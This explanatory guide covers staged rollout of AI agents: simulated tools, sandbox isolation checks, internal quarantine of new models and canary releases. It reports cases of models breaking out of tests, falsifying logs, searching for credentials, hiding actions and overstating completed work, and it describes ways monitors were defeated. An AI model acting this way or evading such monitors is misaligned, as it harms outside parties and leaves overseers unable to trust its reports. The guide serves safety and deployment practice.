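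If the retailer connects the candidate to the real payment service to get a reply, an untested agent can send real refunds to the wrong people, which is the harm the test should prevent. If the retailer makes up the reply, the candidate may act differently than it would with a real one. Williams and colleagues describe the same dilemma for coding agents. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files or services that have since changed, so recreating the calls exactly is often impractical.

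### Six ways to handle a tool call

The options below run roughly from the least realistic to the most realistic, and the risk tends to rise in the same order.

| Option | What happens when the candidate wants to issue a refund | What the retailer can learn | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | The candidate has no refund tool and writes a recommendation | Whether its judgement is sound | An employee acts on bad advice |
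| Previewed writes | The software records the exact call but does not run it | Whether the order number and amount are right | The candidate's later steps rest on a refund that never happened |
| Copy of the environment | The refund goes through in a test shop with invented customers | Whether the call works, including permissions | The copy is out of date, or still has a connection to the live shop |
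| Simulated tools | A model or program writes the payment service's reply | How the candidate continues over many steps | The reply is wrong or looks artificial |
| Read-only services | The candidate looks up real orders, but the software refuses the refund | How it handles current data | Private data reaches the wrong place |
| Approval of each action | An employee approves the call, and the real service runs it | What really follows, including the customer's reaction | The employee approves a bad call |

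GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends a similar sequence for automated workflows that act on code repositories (stores of code and its history). A workflow starts by only reporting, then moves to what GitHub calls "staged" mode, where it previews the changes it would make. If necessary, it then goes through what GitHub calls "shadow evaluation", where, unlike in an ordinary shadow run, it makes the changes, but to a target outside production. Finally, it writes to the live repository.

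GitHub considers a preview sufficient when the main risk is a bad decision. It recommends shadow evaluation when the team has to test permissions, simultaneous runs or the state that the changes leave behind. Suppose a workflow closes duplicate bug reports. A preview might show that the workflow would close report 212 as a duplicate of report 180, and a maintainer can judge whether that is right. But the preview won't show that the workflow lacks permission to close reports in a second repository, or that two copies running at once post the same comment twice.

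GitHub also advises teams to save each prediction when the workflow makes it, instead of reconstructing it from logs, and to record who made any later correction. If the candidate proposes a £30 refund and an experienced employee then pays £20, the candidate was probably wrong, but if an automatic nightly job changed the amount, teams can infer little about the candidate from the difference. The test repository should be temporary, so that nobody starts treating it as the real record.

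Previews become less reliable after the first write. The refund tool has to return a result even though no refund has taken place. If it reports success and the candidate then checks the order, the candidate will find no refund and may try again. The retailer would see two refund calls and could not tell whether the candidate is faulty or reacted sensibly to the contradiction. The retailer should therefore give more weight to the first proposed write in each conversation than to later ones.

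Approving each action avoids such contradictions but takes a lot of work. If 5% of the retailer's 2,000 hourly messages lead to a refund, employees must check 100 refunds an hour. At a minute each, that would occupy almost two people full time, and they would probably become careless. With 1% of the traffic, they would check only one refund an hour. An employee who sees one call at a time can also miss a pattern, such as ten small refunds to the same customer. Since the refunds are real, the retailer should use this option only during quarantine or a canary.

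A single test can combine several options. The candidate could look up real stock levels through a read-only connection, issue refunds in a test shop, and get simulated replies from the delivery company. But even a lookup sends information. A query to the delivery company's website, for example, reveals a parcel number.

### OpenAI's tool simulator

Simulated tools let a team follow an agent through many steps and observe harmful behaviour safely, without touching live services. Anthropic has found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript in simulated deployments. It ran these simulations so that other developers can measure similar failures.

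Williams and colleagues built a simulator for Codex and tested it on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees. A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. GPT-5.4 had produced the original trajectories. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 was the candidate model, and a separate copy of GPT-5.4 generated the tool results.

The simulator could read the original trajectory, so it could return the same result when the candidate repeated one of the old agent's calls and a plausible variation when the call was similar. This helped to reproduce real faults, such as a brief service outage, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The original trajectory is less useful once the candidate acts very differently from the old agent.

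The simulator also had the code as it was at the time, including files that the employee had not yet added to the shared version. When a command needed nothing outside the code, the simulator could run it in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine, and return the real result. For other calls, it could search a database of calls and replies from other conversations to see what a tool normally returns. It could also query read-only versions of network services.

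To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the same conversation with two endings in random order, one from the real trajectory and one from the simulation. The judge had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean that it could not tell the two apart. Each aid they tested seemed to help on its own, and the gains seemed to add up. AI agents had improved the simulator's and the judge's instructions in turn over eight rounds, so the simulator was not just being tested against a carelessly instructed judge.

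The retailer could build a smaller version from its stored conversations, dated copies of its order database and returns policy, and saved replies from the payment service.

### What the realism score leaves open

The score is an average, so it can hide serious errors in a few trajectories. Suppose the simulator were flawless in 99% of cases and obviously fake in the other 1%. The judge would then choose the simulated ending

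0.99 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0 = 49.5%

of the time, which is the published figure. The 1% might be the cases in which an agent deletes a database or contacts an outside company, and a safety test needs those most.

A simulated reply can also be believable and wrong. If the simulator reports that a refund went through, a judge has no reason to doubt it, even if the real payment service would have refused the refund because the gift card had expired. These errors accumulate over long tasks. A simulator that gives one wrong reply in 200 has a 63% chance of giving at least one wrong reply during a task with 200 calls.

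The two endings also came from different models. The judge may have preferred GPT-5.5's work for reasons unrelated to the tools, which would raise the score, or recognised its style, which would lower it. Comparing the simulation's rates of misbehaviour with known rates is a more direct check. When Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own earlier trajectories, the rates in each category were similar to those in real internal use. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, so it is weaker evidence about agents that mainly use outside services, as the retailer's does.

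An agent may also behave differently in a test if it guesses the test's purpose, even when the simulated tool replies look real. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

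Any realism score also goes out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that more capable models get better at detecting inconsistent tool replies, so an environment that once looked real may look artificial to the next generation. The retailer should repeat the comparison for every new candidate, with that candidate as one of the judges.

### An experiment with planted faults

Tests with simulated tools and copied environments can miss faults that appear only with live inputs. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many of these faults a shadow stage would catch after tests in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Their agent was a simulated robot arm with three skills: grasping, aligning and placing objects. For each skill they prepared 14 new versions, six meant as improvements and eight with planted faults. The faults included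 changed input formats, requests for wider permissions, excessive retries and weaker recovery after a failure.

Each version first went through compatibility checks and then the sandbox. In the shadow stage, only the old version moved the arm. Versions that passed went into active use under monitoring, and the software could roll them back.

The sandbox produced 60% of the detections and the shadow stage the other 40%. The sandbox missed every case of unstable retrying, which appeared only when the new version received inputs with live timing. The retailer's candidate could have the same kind of fault and send a second refund request whenever the real payment service is slow. The retailer won't discover this if the test payment service always answers at once.

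The 40% is a share of detections, and one faulty version can cause several. The sandbox alone made 48 detections per run, which implies about 80 in total, although there were only 24 faulty versions. Removing the shadow stage reduced the share of faulty versions caught from 75% to 66.7%, or from 18 to 16 of the 24. The share of activated versions that behaved unsafely rose from 0 to 6.2%. Qin and colleagues calculated these effects from recorded runs. They report that partial reruns came within 2 percentage points, but they list independent reruns as future work.

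The whole process made upgrades safer but gave up much of their benefit:

| Policy | Task success in the last round | Unsafe activations in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% |
| Replace at once | 72.9% | 60% |
| Check, shadow, then activate | 67.4% | 0% |

By these averages, the staged process kept about a quarter of the benefit of upgrading (1.9 of 7.4 percentage points), although Qin and colleagues write that it preserves most of it. With only 15 runs, the differences in task success are uncertain, but the difference in unsafe activations is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

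These percentages would not carry over to a real system. Qin and colleagues built the faults to violate the four kinds of compatibility that their checks measure: interface, permissions, behaviour and recovery. They also chose how many faults of each kind to plant, and more retry faults would have increased the shadow stage's share. The "live" inputs were also simulated. Rollback worked in about 80% of attempts under simulated disturbances, but the simulator could restore the arm's position instantly, while a real arm might be holding something. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a sandbox with unrealistic timing can hide faults that depend on timing.

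Qin and colleagues also give an example of a fault that checks on single actions would miss. A new version grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. Each grip stays within the permitted force, and the arm works faster and succeeds more often. A canary that measured only speed and success would therefore promote the new version. But the rate of anomalies rises from 5% to 18%, and the rollback procedure no longer works properly because it relied on the alignment check.

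### Tests that affected outside systems

A sandbox protects other people only while the agent stays inside it. In 2026, tests at Anthropic and OpenAI affected systems that belonged to others.

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model used the page's form to send the police a false tip. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interpreted the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and not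 trying to deceive anyone. The company found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this and other cases, some of them on US government websites, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. Search Engine Journal describes a test in which an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form instead. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

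Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This makes a broken test environment dangerous, because a model that can't complete its task there may try to do so outside it.

More serious cases had become public on 30 July, in which three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin the review that uncovered them until 23 July, when it also stopped all its cybersecurity tests. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that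 Anthropic adds to released versions.

The model's instructions had falsely described its environment as a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A false statement like this can make a leak worse, because it gives the model reason to treat a real company's website as part of the exercise. Anthropic searched more widely and found four cases, all in evaluations built by the same partner.

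At OpenAI, isolation between agents also failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

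Some agents also searched for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. This matters for staging because teams judge candidates by such records. METR's account is limited because its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week of events. They also left much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable.

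### Checks on isolation

Before each run, the retailer should have an ordinary program inside the test environment try to reach an outside website, the live payment service and another run's files. The run should start only if every attempt fails. A check like this could have shown that the environment Anthropic believed to be offline was actually online. The retailer should also check a partner's environment this way, and repeat the check after any configuration change.

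The network should enforce the boundary, since instructions to the model are easy to leave incomplete. Whoever wrote the instructions for the Philadelphia test had to think of forms to forbid them. If the network blocks everything except a few listed addresses, nobody has to predict what the model might try. Lonkar lists fixed checks that could be used for this, including a list of permitted tools and restrictions on outgoing connections. Similarly, if the candidate should stop before submitting a form, the test page should have no working submit button.

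The test should use payment keys that work only in the test shop, and invented customers whose email addresses don't reach anyone. If the candidate gets out of the test environment, it will have less to misuse.

When a practice form or simulated service fails, the software should end the run so that the candidate cannot look for a substitute. The instructions should let the candidate report that a task is impossible, and the grader should accept that answer when it is true. The retailer can include a few impossible tasks in an environment that has passed the checks, to see whether the candidate stops.

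Runs that share a cache, a database or a software repository may affect one another through it. The retailer can give each run its own copy, or monitor the shared service for messages between runs. It should keep the main log where the candidate can't write to it, and compare the candidate's transcript with the network's own record of connections. If a recorded connection is missing from the transcript, the team should stop the test and find out why.

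Some checks can stop an agent during the run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts from recent internal evaluations. In tests run inside its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden external resources, although models had exploited several configuration mistakes.

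After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards worked. It moved some tests offline and rebuilt others so they no longer touched real sites, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). The new safeguards blocked every reported case when the company tested them. Blocking cases Anthropic already knew about is a sensible minimum, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop new kinds of escape.

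More runs also increase the risk. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* explains that Anthropic repeats evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of affecting an outside system, 5,000 runs have a 39% chance of doing so at least once. The retailer should estimate the risk for the whole test before it starts, and have a named employee review all attempted outside connections every day. That employee needs a list of the outside organisations to notify and the authority to stop the test.

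## Holding a new model in quarantine inside the company

After a new agent passes its sandbox tests, the company's own staff are usually the next to use it. They use it for real work, so they give it real code, working credentials and long tasks. By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

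Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how staff used Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company decided not to release to the general public, for research, model training, security and safeguards. The model sometimes worked with little human involvement, and it could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. It could use the company's computing resources but had no permission to manage access controls.

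Internal use of a model is already deployment, because people act on what the model produces. It can also affect customers who have never used the model. Suppose thirty of the retailer's employees try the candidate, and one asks it to tidy up the returns policy. If the candidate deletes a line by mistake, the incumbent will read the altered policy and give customers wrong answers.

AI developers have a further problem, because their staff may use the new model to work on the systems meant to control it. Anthropic assesses several ways a model could cause harm, including hiding flaws in code, tampering with the training data of later models, and weakening safety research. A model could do any of these even if only staff used it.

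### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new snapshot (a version saved during training) as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Early snapshots could then operate coding agents inside the company. With Mythos Preview, early signs of a large jump in ability made Anthropic worry that a misaligned model could damage its internal systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company introduced a 24-hour review before general internal use.

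During those 24 hours, only a small test group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of agentic internal tools such as Claude Code. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. They included:

| Check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A large automated audit, in which another model invents scenarios and plays the user | Misbehaviour in unusual situations |
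| The same audit with the model's internal signs of suspecting a test suppressed | Good behaviour that depends on that suspicion |
| Tests of the ability to evade safeguards | Whether monitors would notice hidden actions |
| Checks for deliberate underperformance | Dangerous abilities that other tests underestimate |
| Problems to solve without any written reasoning | How much the model can plan out of sight |
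| Replay of a week of real coding prompts from staff | Behaviour on the company's ordinary work |
| A review of recent behaviour in training | Bad habits that training had rewarded |
| Attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys | Willingness to do severe damage |

The team combined the results into one recommendation, and research leadership reviewed it before lifting the block.

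The review found no evidence that the model had consistent goals of its own that conflicted with the company's, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one test, it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of following it.

The checks also found some warning signs. The snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It also sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by reporting steps it had not completed or submitting proofs it had identified as wrong. Anthropic made the model available to staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public could read about the review in the system card, published on 7 April.

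### What the review missed

During internal use, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. The model searched for credentials it had not been given, published internal material against a user's wishes, or shut down colleagues' evaluation jobs when a researcher had asked it to stop only one. In rare cases it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff.

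The company is fairly confident that the model was using unwanted means to finish its users' tasks, not pursuing a hidden goal. If so, the review's main finding was correct, but it didn't settle whether staff could safely give the model credentials, because a careless agent can destroy a day's work without having any goals of its own.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the gap. The review did not test the model hard enough in long agentic tasks, which worried the company most. The automated auditor is poor at simulating very long sessions convincingly, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that they show up only when many transcripts are examined. Restricting the model to a small group also reduced the variety of work it encountered. The team had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

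In Anthropic's later monitoring, attempts to get round restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single stretches of model output), and clear dishonesty appeared in fewer than 0.0002%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a team needs about 30,000 completions at the first rate and 1.5 million at the second. Both rates are upper limits, so the team may need more.

An automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found that the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar behaviour during training, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real use. A team that sees such behaviour in training could plan the quarantine around it, for example by giving the test group tasks that require a permission the model lacks.

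Internal use led to improvements. Anthropic changed the model's training several times with these incidents in mind, and the most severe ones all involved versions from before some of its most effective changes. It also added blocks after the model had used public web services to show confidential information to staff. Much of the risk fell on the company's own systems, although Anthropic had shared early versions with some outside pilot users. That small pilot produced no reports of serious incidents, even though internal use had, so the absence of such reports from a trial with a few users is weak evidence of safety.

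Asking employees what they noticed is also not enough. Staff who used early versions complained about jargon, needless refusals and invented input data, faults that people notice while working. Automated monitoring found the very rare cases of dishonesty among a much larger number of sessions. The retailer should interview its thirty employees and also grade everything the candidate does for them.

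### Choices for the next window

Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the agent software that staff actually use. A company planning its own window could change several things:

| Choice | February 2026 | An option for the next window |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 hours | Continue until the model has completed a set number of long sessions |
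| Group | A small testing group | Start small, then add teams that do different work |
| Permissions | No agentic internal tools | Agentic tools with narrow permissions that widen in steps |
| Rehearsal | Anthropic later concluded that it needed one on an earlier snapshot | Run every check on the earlier snapshot, and on a model with a planted fault |
| Afterwards | General internal use under monitoring | The same, but access ends unless a named person renews it |

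**Length and group size.** Suppose a fault appears in one of every 1,000 long sessions, and each tester starts ten sessions a day. Twenty testers complete 200 sessions in 24 hours, which gives them an 18% chance of seeing the fault. A 95% chance requires 3,000 sessions, which would take 20 people 15 days or 300 people one day.

The larger group also covers more kinds of work, but a fault does more damage there before the company notices it and stops the trial. If that takes two days, 300 people will start another 6,000 sessions, of which about six will contain the fault. Twenty people will start another 400, with an average of 0.4 faulty sessions. A company could begin with twenty people and expand only when its reviewers can recognise a problem within hours.

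Anthropic's block kept the snapshot away from live coding work during the review, but the serious incidents happened when agents had that kind of access. An intermediate step would let the test group use the agent on real tasks with restricted permissions. The retailer's thirty employees might first let the candidate read orders and draft replies, then change delivery dates, and finally issue small refunds with approval. At each step, the candidate should complete a preset number of sessions before it gets more permissions. Otherwise a team could widen them because nothing had happened in a quiet week.

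A short quarantine leaves little time to repair faulty tests. If twelve checks each have an independent 10% chance of a technical fault, the chance that at least one breaks is 72%. Running the checks on an earlier snapshot of the model exposes such faults before the quarantine begins. It also provides a baseline, so the team can tell whether an odd result is new or also appeared in the earlier snapshot.

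A rehearsal can also show what the checks miss. Anthropic has run four exercises in which it audited models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. The audits caught the misaligned models in the first three exercises. In the fourth, the model put faults into code only after several sessions that shared one memory file, and the audit missed it, but Anthropic's monitoring system detected the behaviour.

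In the same document, Anthropic says that its current internal use would not trigger this behaviour, but that a new tool could. Quarantine is therefore evidence only about the work that staff do and the tools they have at the time. If the retailer gives its agent a shared memory a month after the quarantine ends, it should quarantine the agent again with the memory in place.

One advantage of internal use over artificial tests is that a model has no reason to mistake real work for an evaluation. Anthropic therefore treats internal use as key evidence, but warns that staff may not produce the strange or hostile situations that occur outside the company. For example, employees testing the retailer's assistant are unlikely to keep lying about a broken kettle to get a refund.

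### Monitoring after the window ends

Once all staff can use the model, monitoring has to find problems missed during the window. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used two monitors, both based on the older Claude Opus 4.6. The first read only the model's output. It covered all traffic from the most common agent programs and 5% of other completions that showed signs of tool use. The second also read the prompts, and it checked a 25% sample of the actions in the common programs, plus everything the first monitor had flagged.

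Sampling works better for long misbehaviour than for a single bad action. If a session contains ten actions and each has a 25% chance of selection, the chance that the second monitor reads at least one is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

But one particular action still has only a 25% chance unless the first monitor flags it. In a less common agent program, the first monitor has about a 5% chance of reading one particular action. The retailer should grade every action before considering a sample, because its quarantine is small enough to allow it.

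After software had removed common false alarms, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 sessions a week. This monitoring works after the fact, so it can detect that a document was leaked but can't prevent the leak. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently well-informed model could in principle predict some gaps in coverage, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. The company thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit these weaknesses competently unless its prompt describes them.

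METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an outside test of these defences. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems and tried to defeat the monitoring while acting in place of an AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors did not have access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR believes that with access they would have raised the alarm almost immediately. It concludes that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors.

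That reassurance depends on a model writing down its plans where a monitor can read them. The February review had already found that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at reasoning without writing anything. A company that relies on reading a model's plans should therefore repeat METR's exercise when a new model gets better at such unwritten reasoning.

### Later Anthropic models

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes substantial internal use of early snapshots before release. Feedback on early versions included more cases of the model violating explicit instructions. Monitoring showed that Mythos 5 worked around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview, again in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In at least one case, parallel agents with shared resources used aggressive tactics against one another to finish their assigned maths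 problems. A small test group might never run enough agents side by side to reveal this behaviour.

The reported rates are too coarse to show whether models are improving. With a million completions a day, "fewer than 0.01%" could mean anything from zero to almost 100 cases a day. Exact counts for each version, and the number of completions the monitors read, would be more useful.

In July, Anthropic again reported on internal monitoring for Claude Opus 5. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. In the same card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its cybersecurity tests,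 so the new rating did not come from internal monitoring alone.

The April card has a section on the review before internal use, but the tables of contents in the June and September cards list no such section. Anthropic may have repeated the review without giving it a heading. It would help outsiders to know the dates of each quarantine, the permissions that applied during it, and who decided to end it.

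A company may keep some models in-house for a long time without putting them through the tests it requires before a release. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 discusses an internal "Model 2" that was more capable than Mythos 5. The difference was small and uncertain, at about 1.5 points on Anthropic's index. Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

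*Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) lists another disclosure from the same document, in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. A quarantine can't contain agents that the monitoring doesn't cover, so the retailer should issue the candidate's credentials only through software that logs every call. That way nobody can start an unlogged agent by accident. The retailer should also require the review before anyone receives those credentials, whether or not it plans to give the model to customers.

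### Other developers and outside reviewers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have rules for internal use. OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025 covers agents that only its own staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Both rules depend on a model's capability, so a company has to judge that capability before giving the model to staff. OpenAI's simulated forecasts for its internal coding work could provide evidence for such a decision.

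Outside review of internal use is fairly new. In February 2026 METR began a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. It covers 16 February to 16 March, which includes the internal release of Mythos Preview. Reviewing a period instead of a product release lets outsiders examine models that the public has not seen. The results go out of date when a company gives its staff a stronger model, so the reviews have to be repeated.

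Reviewers also need access to more than the incidents a company has already found. After its cybersecurity tests reached real systems, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR may read transcripts outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it.

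Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the Mythos Preview case shows why tests before deployment can't be the main means of control. They want companies to rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and "recurrent authorization", or renewing a system's permission to operate at intervals. The incidents support this, since monitoring during real use found what the 24-hour review had missed. But a review before deployment is the only chance to stop a model that would steal its own weights on the first day, because monitoring might detect the theft too late.

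The retailer could apply recurrent authorisation by making the candidate's refund permission expire every two weeks. To renew it, a named employee who did not build the assistant would read the incident log, check how many sessions the graders had covered, and confirm that the candidate still had the same tools. If nobody renewed the permission in time, the refund tool would stop working.

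## Releasing to a small share of users

Employees in a quarantine can tell the retailer what went wrong. Customers in a canary usually don't know they are using a new version, so the retailer learns about that version mainly by comparing these customers with those still using the incumbent.

### Forming the two groups

The retailer should assign each customer, rather than each message, to one version. Otherwise a customer could get an answer from the candidate, base the next question on it, and send that question to the incumbent. The candidate would then affect the control group's results, which Google warns about. A simple method is to hash the customer number together with the release number and use the result to sort customers into 100 buckets. The candidate serves buckets 1 to 5 at first, and the retailer adds buckets to raise the share, so nobody switches back and forth. Because the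 hash includes the release number, a different 5% of customers bears the initial risk of each release.

The control group should run in the same hours as the canary and on similar machines. If the candidate starts on fresh servers with empty caches, it will look slow next to an incumbent that has been running for weeks. The retailer can give 5% of customers the candidate and another 5% a freshly started copy of the incumbent, and leave the other 90% on the incumbent that is already running. Comparing the two small groups removes most of the difference between machines. But the smaller control group gives a less precise baseline, so detecting a rise in violations from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about ten days instead of one week.

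Matched groups can still mislead if they share a database. A candidate that overloads it slows both versions down, and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore recommends absolute limits alongside the comparison. It also strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries contaminate each other's results. (In the Claude Code case, two unrelated experiments made a bug harder to find.)

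Google suggests using at most about a dozen measures, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users notice. Each measure should cover a period no longer than the canary. If a canary has run for 30 minutes and the team looks at errors over the past hour, a fault from before the canary began could make a good candidate fail.

### The first share and the steps up

A small first share limits the damage but measures slowly. If a fraction *q* of the traffic goes to the candidate and the rest to the incumbent, the variance of the difference between them is proportional to

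1 / (*q*(1 − *q*)),

which is smallest when *q* is 0.5. At 5% the variance is 5.3 times as large as at 50%, so an equally precise test takes about 5.3 times as long.

Teams at LinkedIn often ignored this, according to *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018). The company ran over 5,000 experiments a year, each with an average of four steps lasting about six days, and teams waited almost as long at 5% of traffic as at 50%. For almost all of LinkedIn's measures, a longer run added little after the first week, so 10% of traffic for one week was more likely to give a significant result than 5% for two weeks. Most people in a company poll thought the opposite.

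Keeping a change at a small share of users can do more harm than expanding it to a larger share. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that lowers revenue by 1%. Two weeks at 10% would not reveal the loss, but two days at 50% would. The first test loses as much revenue as 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 days of full exposure, and the second as much as 2 × 0.50 = 1 day.

They recommend using the small early steps only to check for serious risk, without waiting for statistical significance, and then spending at least a week at 50% of users. A one-day test gives too much weight to heavy users, and people's first reactions to a new design can fade. After that, the team can use short steps to check whether the servers can handle the load. A team with a clear question about lasting effects can also keep about 5% of users on the old version for a month or more.

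The retailer could adapt this as follows:

| Candidate's share | Soak period | Candidate's answers | What the step can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | 480 | Crashes, failed tool calls, and violations more common than 1 in 160 |
| 5% | 2 days | 4,800 | Violations more common than 1 in 1,600 |
| 50% | 7 days | 168,000 | A rise in violations from 0.1% to about 0.13% |
| 100%, with the incumbent still loaded | 1 day, including the busiest hour | 48,000 | Whether the servers cope with the full load |

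*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests a prompt canary of about the size given in the second row, which can catch an obvious fault but is too small to measure a slight one.

LinkedIn's experiments mostly put clicks and revenue at risk. A retailer whose assistant could leak addresses should not give the candidate to half its customers until a shadow run has met the strictest limits. Wu and Xu cap the canary's share, and the candidate may serve all traffic only after a full soak period at that cap without breaking its contract. Time at lower shares doesn't count. If the retailer edits the prompt during a soak period, it should restart the period, because the edited version is a new candidate.

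### Starting where mistakes do little harm

The retailer also chooses which messages the candidate answers first. Questions about opening hours and deliveries are a sensible start, because a wrong answer there wastes some of a customer's time, whereas a wrong refund promise costs money and leads to disputes.

This makes the sample unrepresentative. Suppose a fifth of all messages concern refunds, and the candidate breaks a constraint in 0.85% of those answers and 0.05% of the others. Its overall rate is

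0.2 × 0.85% + 0.8 × 0.05% = 0.21%,

which is just over the retailer's limit of 0.2%. A canary without refund messages would show 0.05% and look very safe. If the canary includes some refund messages but too few, the retailer can correct the total by weighting each group by its normal share of traffic. No weighting can make up for a group that is missing entirely. Each time the retailer admits a new kind of message, it should therefore start again with a small share for that kind.

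A more ambitious approach is to predict which requests the new version will get wrong and send those to the old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tests this by sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version, to catch cases that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. For one update, on maths problems, the new version's own confidence caught 40.0% of these cases, and a signal that compares the two versions caught 26.7%. For another, on programming problems, the confidence signal caught none and the comparison caught 29.4%.

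Only the last of these brought a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because sending requests back also loses the new model's correct answers. The better signal was picked after the results were known, which a company can't do before a release. Sorting messages by the harm a mistake would do is more dependable, since the retailer knows that harm in advance.

### What should trigger a rollback

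Software can roll back a candidate automatically on clear signals, such as a crash rate above its limit, a tool call outside the candidate's permissions or a confirmed leak. Missing results should also trigger a rollback. The system that Sadeghian and colleagues tested rolls back a canary and sends an alert if too few results arrive by a deadline. The retailer needs the same rule because, if its grader stopped working over a weekend, a candidate could pass only because its failures weren't being recorded.

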